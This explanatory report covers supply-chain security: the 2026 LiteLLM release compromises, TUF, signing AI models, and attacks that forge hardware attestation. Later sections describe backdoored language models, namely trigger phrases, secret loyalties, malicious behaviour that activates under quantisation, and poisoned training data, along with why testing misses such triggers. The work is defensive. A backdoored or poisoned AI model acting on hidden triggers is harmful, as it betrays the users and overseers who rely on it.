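Companies that use models from several AI developers often send all their requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request to the right model. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that supports some 140 AI providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. It stores a company's access keys for all its AI providers, and anyone who copies those keys can run models at the company's expense. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

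### The key that nobody revoked

On May 27, 2026, a configuration file containing a master key appeared in one of LiteLLM's public GitHub repositories. The key gave access to an internal platform that the company used to run coding agents. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says that the team quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. An attacker used it to enter the platform on October 10, 136 days after the leak.

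The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub, so it held a GitHub login token. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, although the company could have created one limited to that task. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so it didn't require a second factor, even for sensitive changes.

The attacker now controlled every LiteLLM repository. They added temporary branches with automated jobs that sent out any secrets the jobs could read, which gave them similar tokens from two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places these changes between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC on October 10.

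LiteLLM first suspected a different cause, a recently patched flaw in an internal server, and thought the attacker had found the tokens in that server's logs, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Wang says that some beliefs in those early updates proved wrong or incomplete. The later account is more detailed, but it also comes from the company.

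### A release with two stolen approvals

LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a private release repository, signed container images (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. In the week of the October attack, the company relaxed the laptop rule to ship bug fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release.

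The attacker wanted the release job to fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". They proposed the change in the normal way but couldn't get it approved. On October 21 they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change. They then started the release with one stolen token, approved it with another, and deleted the records of the run.

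The released packages were signed and malicious, although the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the container image named the lookalike repository. A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen in that repository's name, but a program comparing the record with the expected repository would have rejected the image.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the program never used LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, signing keys and browser passwords, and tried to read the AI providers' keys from LiteLLM's database. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. PyPI had already blocked the package by then, but this did not protect people whose credentials had been stolen.

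### Comparison with the March attack

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Access used | A stolen PyPI token | Stolen GitHub tokens |
| Official release process | Bypassed | Used |
| Time on PyPI | Most likely about two and a half hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000, possibly including a second package | About 49,000 |
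| Attacker | Linked to TeamPCP | Unidentified |

In March, LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. LiteLLM's maintainers believe that a compromised version of Trivy read the long-lived release credentials stored in the build system. PyPI's incident report also traces the attack to Trivy, and covers a second hijacked package, Telnyx. The attackers uploaded their LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI, so the project's release checks never ran.

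Both attacks used Python's start-up files to launch malware. This is weak evidence of a common attacker, because researchers had publicly described the method after March. The stolen credentials don't connect the attacks either, because LiteLLM replaced its affected keys in March and the master key leaked two months later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but no one has identified the October attacker.

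Sources disagree about how long the March exposure lasted. lilMONSTER, a security company's blog, cites PyPI's report for the download count and for a quarantine after 2 hours 32 minutes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions one estimate of about 40 minutes and another of more than six hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, Wiz based the October download count on public download data.

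Download counts can overstate the number of infections, because automated systems may fetch the same package many times and security companies download packages to study them. For the March incident, the security company Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, which is a better guide to the number of victims. When Martin wrote five days after the October release, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from it.

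Most of the October exposure came after outsiders had spotted the malware. Several security companies detected it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, and a researcher reported the attack 27 minutes after publication. It was then just after 5 a.m. in California, and LiteLLM didn't learn of the problem until shortly before 6. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

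### How The Update Framework works

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that limits what an attacker can do with any one stolen key. Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and colleagues described it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own public keys.

TUF divides the authority to publish among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file.

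| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys are usually kept |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The approved files, with their lengths and hashes | Preferably offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Often on a server |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot | On a server, because it signs often |

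Suppose that the maker of the hospital's assistant adopts TUF. The hospital's server starts with a copy of the root file, which it received when staff first installed the assistant. To look for an update, it takes these steps:

1. It asks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. This lets the maker replace a stolen key without visiting each server. (A key built into a machine's firmware can be much harder to replace.)
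2. It fetches the timestamp file, then checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number.
3. It fetches the snapshot and confirms that it matches the timestamp file. No targets list may have a lower version number than the server has seen before.
4. It fetches the targets list that the snapshot names and checks that enough targets keys have signed it.
5. It downloads the new version of the assistant and compares its length and hash with the targets list.

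The version numbers protect against replay. If an attacker sends last year's targets list to reintroduce an old security hole, the server rejects it because it has already received a list with a higher number. The maker can still withdraw a bad release by signing a new, higher-numbered list that points back to an older version of the assistant. A newly installed server has no earlier list to compare against, so it depends more on expiry dates.

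Expiry dates also help a server detect that someone is withholding updates. An attacker who controls the network can keep sending the server old files with valid signatures. If the timestamp file expires after a day, the server will soon refuse it and can raise an alarm. TUF can't deliver the missing update, and the alarm is reliable only if the server's clock is correct.

Large projects can have several targets lists, perhaps one for the program and another for the model file. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining a new program with an old model that was never meant to run with it.

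An intruder who takes over the maker's update server may get the timestamp and snapshot keys. They can then hide new releases for as long as they keep signing fresh timestamps. They can't approve a file of their own unless they also get enough of the targets keys, so the maker should keep those keys somewhere else.

### Thresholds and independence

A threshold is the number of keys that must sign before a machine accepts a file. Suppose that three engineers each hold a targets key, that any two must sign, and that each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. An attacker succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

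$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

The rule therefore fails with probability 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single key. If one account controls all three keys, an attacker who takes it over gets them all, and the probability of failure returns to 5%.

A higher threshold makes theft harder but also makes the company more likely to lock itself out. In the next table, each engineer also has a 5% chance of losing their key, for example when a device breaks.

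| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the company can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

LiteLLM's relaxed rule required approval from two engineers, but the approvals weren't independent. The owner's token let the attacker run jobs that collected the other two tokens, and would also have let them remove the rule. Wang thinks the attacker used separate accounts only to attract less attention. Independent approvals would have required signing keys on separate devices and a check that LiteLLM's GitHub owner couldn't switch off.

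### What TUF would have changed at LiteLLM

TUF would not have affected the early steps of the October attack. Its expiry dates apply only to its own signed files, so the leaked master key would still have worked. A separate rule that such keys expire after 90 days would have made the leaked key useless by late August. TUF also doesn't protect GitHub tokens or check which repository a release job uses. It protects files only after they are built, so it would not have detected the altered builds at SolarWinds either.

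TUF could have stopped the attack at signing, depending on where LiteLLM kept its targets keys. If the release job could use them, it would have signed the malicious packages as usual. If two engineers had to sign on their own devices, the three GitHub tokens would not have been enough, and installers that checked TUF's files would have rejected the release. The same applies to the container image the attacker published as "latest".

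The engineers would still have had to check what they were signing. LiteLLM was releasing fixes unusually often that week, and an engineer might have signed a release because a colleague seemed to have started it. Comparing the package with the clean source code would have exposed the added files.

Offline targets keys would also have stopped the March attack, because the attacker could not have produced the signatures with only a PyPI token. But if LiteLLM had stored those keys with its other release credentials, the compromised scanner could have taken them too.

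Adopting TUF on PyPI would not automatically provide this protection. Under PEP 458, a plan PyPI accepted in 2020, the registry signs for uploaded packages with keys on its servers. That protects users against a tampered copy of PyPI, but PyPI would have signed for the malicious LiteLLM versions like any other upload. A companion proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign with their own keys, but they would have to look after those keys, which many volunteers have been reluctant to do.

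### The CrowdStrike failure and staged release

An update can cause enormous damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The file was genuine and came through the proper channel, but it made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when only 20 were available. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a bug and failed to catch the error.

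Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so Windows crashed too, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but if a computer couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, someone had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the file. The file would have passed every check in TUF, because CrowdStrike had meant to publish it.

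Staged release limits this kind of damage. The maker sends an update to a small group of machines and expands to larger groups only if the first machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent configuration files to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. It introduced stages for these files after the failure.

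Staging works best for faults that are easy to see. The maker can notice when a machine crashes and stops reporting, but a machine keeps running normally after its passwords are stolen. The malware in the LiteLLM releases could begin stealing credentials the first time Python started, so even a small first group would have lost theirs. An attacker who controls the release system may also be able to skip the stages. Customers can guard against that by staging updates themselves. The hospital could first install each new version on a test server that holds no patient records or valuable keys.

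### Waiting or repairing quickly

The two LiteLLM attacks are good evidence for waiting before installing an update. Even if the longest estimate for March is right, a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions in both cases. Naming an exact version to install (pinning) also protects users until they change that version. lilMONSTER estimates that 40–50% of users had not pinned LiteLLM or Telnyx.

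Waiting periods that judged a file by the age of its release had a loophole, because an attacker could have added a malicious file to a release that was months old. PyPI now refuses new files for releases older than 14 days, according to a statement by PyPI's Seth Larson quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used the loophole.

LiteLLM users have just as much reason to update quickly. The security company Check Point found a flaw in the software that let a user with minimal privileges reach its administrative functions and run malware. A second flaw could send the AI providers' keys to an attacker's server. TechRadar told users to install the corrected version, 1.83.9, as soon as possible. A company that waited would have remained exposed to publicly known flaws.

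Attackers have also become faster at exploiting flaws. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Waiting a day to install a fix therefore matters more than it used to, though much longer delays are still the bigger problem. For example, the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier.

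How long to wait therefore depends on what the update fixes. Suppose a new release has a 0.02% chance of containing malware that somebody will discover within a day. If the release only adds features, waiting a day removes that risk with almost no downside. If it fixes a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting each day, waiting adds 50 times as much risk as it removes, assuming both kinds of attack do equal harm.

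If urgent fixes can skip the waiting period, attackers have a reason to label their malware as an urgent fix. Before making an exception, the hospital could require confirmation from someone outside the project, such as the researchers who found the flaw. The project's own announcement isn't enough, because an attacker with the owner's GitHub token could write that too. In the meantime, the hospital can reduce its exposure without installing anything, for example by removing unnecessary gateway accounts. The first flaw Check Point described required such an account, so there would have been fewer ways to exploit it.

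Software makers face the same conflict when they approve releases. LiteLLM gave up its office laptop rule to get fixes out faster. It could have kept signing keys on separate devices and given them to more engineers, so that two were usually available. With five keys instead of three, each still with a 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least two rises from 0.725% to about 2.3%, which is still less than half the 5% risk of relying on one key.

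## Signing AI model files

The company behind the hospital's assistant probably downloaded an open model from a hub such as Hugging Face and adapted it, rather than training one from scratch. A secure update channel delivers whatever the company put into the release, including a model that somebody had swapped before the company downloaded it. A signature on the model files lets the company check that they came from the developer it expected.

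### The OpenSSF specification

A model is usually a folder of files. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, for example, takes up 17.6 gigabytes, nearly all of it in four files of weights. The folder also holds small files that specify the model's structure, how to split text into pieces it can process (the tokenizer), and how to format instructions and messages for it (the chat template). An attacker can change the model's behaviour by altering these small files.

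If developers signed each file separately, users could combine genuine files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Signing the whole folder as one block prevents this, but then a user who needs only some of the files has to download and check them all. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) chose a third method for its specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature over a list of the files. The signing program takes these steps:

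1. It hashes every file. It can split very large files and hash the parts in parallel.
2. It writes each file's name and hash into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate or public key in one small file next to the model.

To verify the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it came from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends doing this after the download and again just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files in between.

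The signature file for IBM's model is only 11.1 kilobytes. The manifest covers the documentation as well as the weights, so IBM seems to have replaced the signature file when it revised the model's README, even though the weights hadn't changed.

### One altered file

Suppose a developer signs a model made up of three files. An attacker who controls a download server adds a line to the chat template that tells the model to favour one company's drugs. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

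| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| Tokenizer | 52fa | 52fa | Match |
| Chat template | b809 | 14d3 | Mismatch |

The program rejects the model, even though the attacker didn't touch the weights. In a similar test, Red Hat deleted a real Granite model's configuration file, and verification failed.

The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. They could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so only checking the signer's identity would expose it.

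Users therefore need to know in advance who should have signed. IBM's *Signature verification* tells them to require a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service. IBM gives a different address for some of its add-ons, so users can't safely guess. If they copy the address from the page that offers the model, an attacker who can edit that page can change both the address and the model.

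### A company's own key or Sigstore

OMS works with a company's own long-lived key or with Sigstore's temporary ones. The format is the same, but users rely on different things.

| | Company's own key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | A signing key, perhaps for years | A login account or the identity of an automated job |
| What the user must know | The company's public key or root certificate | The signer's identity and login service |
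| Public record of each signature | None, unless the company publishes one | An entry in a transparency log |

With Sigstore, a training job can request a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the signature file includes proof that the signature was logged. The paper recommends Sigstore as the default for all model developers.

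Sigstore also overstates what its log does when it claims that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's name. The log only gives the company a chance to notice such a release. According to the signing tool's PyPI page, signers should watch the log for their own identity, and the program that would do this for them is still in development.

A flaw in Sigstore has also undermined the protection that short lifetimes offer. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the flaw let a thief with one stolen login token keep signing permanently. Chainguard, which sells hardened software, found the flaw and published a remedy.

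NVIDIA signs its models with its own key. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the public certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service might therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company that had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

### Software that trusts a name

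Much software identifies a Hugging Face model only by the name of the account that published it and the model's title. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old title. Software that requests the original model by name then receives the new model's files.

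The danger is easier to miss if the organisation first transferred its models to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so code that uses the old name keeps working and nobody has reason to update it. If a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, that model takes priority over the redirect.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names for each service, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be reused this way. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher account no longer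 exists and blocks their deployment to Vertex AI.

Unit 42 recommends pinning each model to an exact version, identified by a hash, which would have kept the newcomer's files out. But Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash can't show whether the files were the right ones to begin with, so a company that pinned a model after the takeover would keep loading the attacker's version.

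Checking the original developer's signature would solve both problems, as long as it doesn't identify the signer only by a reusable account name. In 2025, Google's model hub Kaggle tried out automatic signing, in which the hub signs each upload with the identity of the uploader's account. If a hub did this and let people reuse old account names, the newcomer's signature could carry the same name as the original developer's. To tell them apart, the hub would have to include a permanent identifier in the signature, such as an account number that it never reissues.

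### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels. The last column applies them to the hospital's assistant.

| Level | What the signed records cover | What the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | The files are the ones the company released |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files and the models and other components they came from | The company adapted a particular signed model |
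| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Details of training, testing and compliance, in a form that software can check | The records meet the hospital's rules, such as a minimum score on a medical test |

Level 2 would be most useful after something went wrong. If researchers found a hidden fault in a popular model, companies could search the signed records for every product based on it. At Level 3, the hospital's software could reject a model automatically if its record lacked a required test.

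All of these records are claims by whoever signed them, so a developer can sign a false test score. CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that developer less once they find out. CoSAI also recommends signing the model both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could change it in between.

Most current signatures seem to be at Level 1. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, the OpenSSF tool did not yet support signed provenance. Level 2 also requires cooperation from earlier developers. If the base model is unsigned, the company can sign its own changes but can't prove where the model came from.

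### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major hub to do so. NVIDIA (2026) lists two versions of a Nemotron model from August 2026 as signed, so the practice has continued. The catalogue also includes a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but is weaker evidence about what happened to the model at Meta.

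IBM signs all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though its instructions describe model signing as experimental. Red Hat signs the models it has tested for its customers. Kaggle's automatic signing was a prototype, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

These signers account for a small part of the public supply. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) says that many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from. The abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), says that AI models are "almost never" signed and verified, though this is a practitioner's impression rather than a count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*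 (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but before OMS existed. There seems to be no public count of models with an OMS signature today. Even 10,000 signed models would be only 0.5% of 2 million, although they could account for a larger share of downloads if they were popular.

An earlier signing option on Hugging Face let developers use GPG, an older program that requires each person to look after their own long-lived key. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that few developers used it, probably because managing the keys took effort and signing slowed uploads. Hugging Face instead scans uploaded files for malware and exposed passwords, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Scanning can catch malicious code in a file, but it doesn't establish who made the model.

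There seem to be no public figures on how many users verify signatures either, but the procedure suggests that few do. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download the model, its signature and the certificate separately, then run another program to check them. Users can load the model without doing this. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only for users who verify the signature.

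Automatic checks would help more than asking people to run commands to verify models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that verifies models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Red Hat's version checks signatures before the software that uses the model can start. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026) still calls it a technology preview, which suggests that routine verification is at an early stage.

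### Copies, add-ons and tools

Many people never run the files that the original developer signed. They use quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer, or fine-tuned copies, which someone has trained further for a particular task. Both processes change the weight files, so the original signature no longer matches, and whoever made the copy has to sign it. Hugging Face (2026) says that individuals and small groups who make such copies now influence much of what typical users can run.

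A signed quantised copy of a model can be dangerous even if the person who made the copy was honest. An attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously once someone quantises it. The developer's tests on the full-precision model would then be poor evidence of how the copy behaves.

Software can partly reconstruct a model's missing history by comparing weights. To determine whether two models have a common origin, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit looks for patterns that survive fine-tuning. Help Net Security notes that this could reveal that a supposedly new model is a modified copy of another. But the kit is built to recognise related models despite their differences, so a copy with a hidden fault could still match its parent, even though a signature check would reject it.

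The behaviour of the hospital's assistant also depends on text and files outside the model folder. The company writes its own instructions for the model, and may load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. IBM signs each of its adapters separately. If the signatures on the model and the adapter are both valid, the hospital knows who released each, but not whether anyone tested them together.

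An assistant that can act also reads descriptions of its tools to decide when to use them. An attacker who changes the description of a prescription tool could mislead a model whose files are intact. *CTMS*, a 2026 proposal, notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, does not verify that these descriptions are accurate or unchanged. It proposes that whoever writes a description sign it through Sigstore. NVIDIA already uses OMS to sign skills, which are folders of instructions and files that teach an agent a task. NVIDIA warns that strict verification should fail if someone later adds an unsigned file to the folder.

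### Authentic models that are unsafe

Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable. In that demonstration, researchers altered a finished model to state a false fact and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. A signature couldn't have exposed the same fault if it had come from poisoned data in the developer's own training set, because the developer would have signed the resulting model as its own. TanStack's malicious packages similarly came with valid provenance.

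Banerjee and Aarne distinguish several kinds of hidden fault. A basic backdoor makes a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would look for opportunities to serve the attacker in all its work, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may acquire them soon. They worry least about systematic political bias, since ordinary testing can find it fairly easily.

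Testing is much less reliable against a well-designed trigger. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger phrase. The chance that at least one test sets off the backdoor is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two triggers appear together. If each trigger independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a prompt, the chance of both appearing is 1 in 100 million, and 10,000 tests have only about a 0.01% chance of finding the backdoor. An attacker could also choose a phrase that no tester would think to use.

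Developers can also screen the training data, look for suspicious patterns in the weights, and monitor the model during use to block harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these methods significantly underdeveloped. Signing supports them in a limited way by letting the hospital confirm that it is running the model someone tested.

### Signing the whole life cycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every stage from the training data to the model's answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF by one author, and not an IETF standard. Its stated expiry date was October 2, 2026.

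Under the draft, the developer would hash every training document and sign a single value that commits to the whole collection. The signed record for the weights would include the hash of the data record, and the record for a quantised copy would include the hash of the weights record. An auditor could follow these links back from a running model to its training data. The developer could also prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest.

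The records can't prove that the developer trained only on those documents, since a dishonest developer could leave some out. They also don't show that the documents were harmless. The draft's sample record covers 15 million documents and lists none as flagged by screening. Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, which would be about 0.0017% of that collection. Screening could miss them, and signing the result doesn't make the screening more reliable.

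For quantised copies, the draft would record how far each layer's weights had moved from the originals, so that users could reject a copy with unusually large changes. This could catch crude tampering but might miss the attack in which quantisation itself activates the malicious behaviour, because an attacker can keep the changes within the range of normal rounding. Sharif also acknowledges that anyone who stole the provider's root key could forge the entire chain.

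A customer who uses a model through a hosted service never receives the model files, so a signature on them is of little direct use. Sharif's draft proposes that the service sign each response, together with hashes of the customer's request and the model's weights. The customer could later prove what the service answered. But a provider that quietly switched to a cheaper model could still sign the hash of the expensive one, so the draft calls for hardware attestation to tie the signing key to the model that the machine has loaded.

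## Hardware attestation and the extraction of its keys

A service that signs its model's answers, as Sharif's draft proposes, is only as trustworthy as the hardware that holds the signing key. On an AI server, that hardware is usually two kinds of chip from different makers. The main processor (CPU) runs the operating system and the program that handles requests, while graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the model's arithmetic. The hospital's records pass through both, so both must protect them.

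Trusted execution environments have grown to cover more of the machine. Intel's SGX, an early design, isolates part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's software can't read it. NVIDIA brought similar protection to its GPUs with the H100, which also encrypts data sent between the GPU and CPU.

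### How a customer checks an AI server

The steps below apply to a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes the CPU's part, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) describes the GPU's.

1. The CPU hashes the contents of the protected virtual machine as it creates it.
2. The hospital sends the virtual machine a nonce, the unpredictable number that shows a report is new.
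3. A checking program inside the virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificates, which lead from the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The program uses its own copy of that root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
4. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The program compares them with signed lists of approved values from NVIDIA and confirms that the GPU's protection is on.
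5. The virtual machine adds the nonce and the GPU's result to the CPU's report. An Intel program then signs the report with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for.
6. The hospital checks the signatures, the nonce and the hashes. If they are all as expected, it sends the records.

A developer who rents servers to run a secret model can use the same procedure. The developer stores the weights on the server in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only after the server passes the check. Someone who forges the report can therefore obtain the key and decrypt the weights.

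Customers can buy this check as a service. Intel (2026) describes a combined check of the virtual machine and the GPU that works with NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200. Customers still have to take much of the GPU's design on trust, because NVIDIA doesn't publish it. Gu and colleagues inferred how the H100 works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. They found that, with protection switched on, the server's owner could still read the GPU's control data in 1,042 of about 4.2 million places. They didn't show that any of these were dangerous, but asked NVIDIA to explain their purpose.

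### Binding the two reports together

A matching nonce shows that both reports are new, but not that they came from the same server. A dishonest cloud company could run the hospital's virtual machine on a server whose GPU has its protection switched off, and forward the nonce to a properly configured GPU in another building. That GPU would sign a genuine report, so the hospital would receive two valid signatures and two correct nonces.

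To prevent this, the virtual machine has to run the attestation check on the GPU it will actually use, set up an encrypted connection with it, and include the result in the report that the CPU signs. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's result this way. The hospital can trust the result because the CPU's report identifies the program in the virtual machine that produced it.

The GPU's evidence therefore depends on the CPU's. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Someone who can forge the CPU's report can attach any GPU report to it without stealing anything from NVIDIA.

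### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two research teams showed that such forgeries were cheap. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM on September 30, and Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap the same day. The WireTap team published TEE.fail on October 28. In all three attacks, the researchers placed a small device between the processor and its memory.

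| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory | A key that signs false SGX reports | An Intel key that allows false SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, a program's signing key |

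*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the same design choice. If a server processor writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted result is identical. An observer who sees these repetitions can learn about the data without the encryption key. Older consumer chips with SGX avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte, which is far more useful for running an AI model.

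Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, and say that a computer hobbyist could do the same. The WireTap attack extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The WireTap team used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network, which sent them a secret meant only for protected machines.

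TEE.fail was the most serious of the three for AI servers because it also works against TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The researchers extracted the Intel key that certifies the keys used to sign reports. They took it from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, so a customer who required the latest updates would still have accepted forged reports.

The team then used a forged Intel report to defeat the check on an NVIDIA GPU, presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection. If the hospital's assistant had run on such a server, the server's owner could have read every record.

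On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted only a signing key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk states that a $1,000 device extracted attestation keys from both makers' processors, but the researchers' own summary does not claim this. A later paper by other researchers, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), reports a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, that extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's chips derive a new key when a firmware update is installed, but someone who has that secret could derive the new key too.

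### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop an attacker with physical access. Intel cites its 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption, and decided not to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the later attack doesn't change this position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Some newer Intel processors have a setting that gives additional protection against Battering RAM's method. Intel also advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

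The reply is reasonable if the hospital trusts the cloud company's buildings and staff and is mainly worried about remote intruders. An intruder who takes over the cloud's management software still can't read the encrypted memory without also exploiting a software flaw. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says this makes an attack like TEE.fail much harder there.

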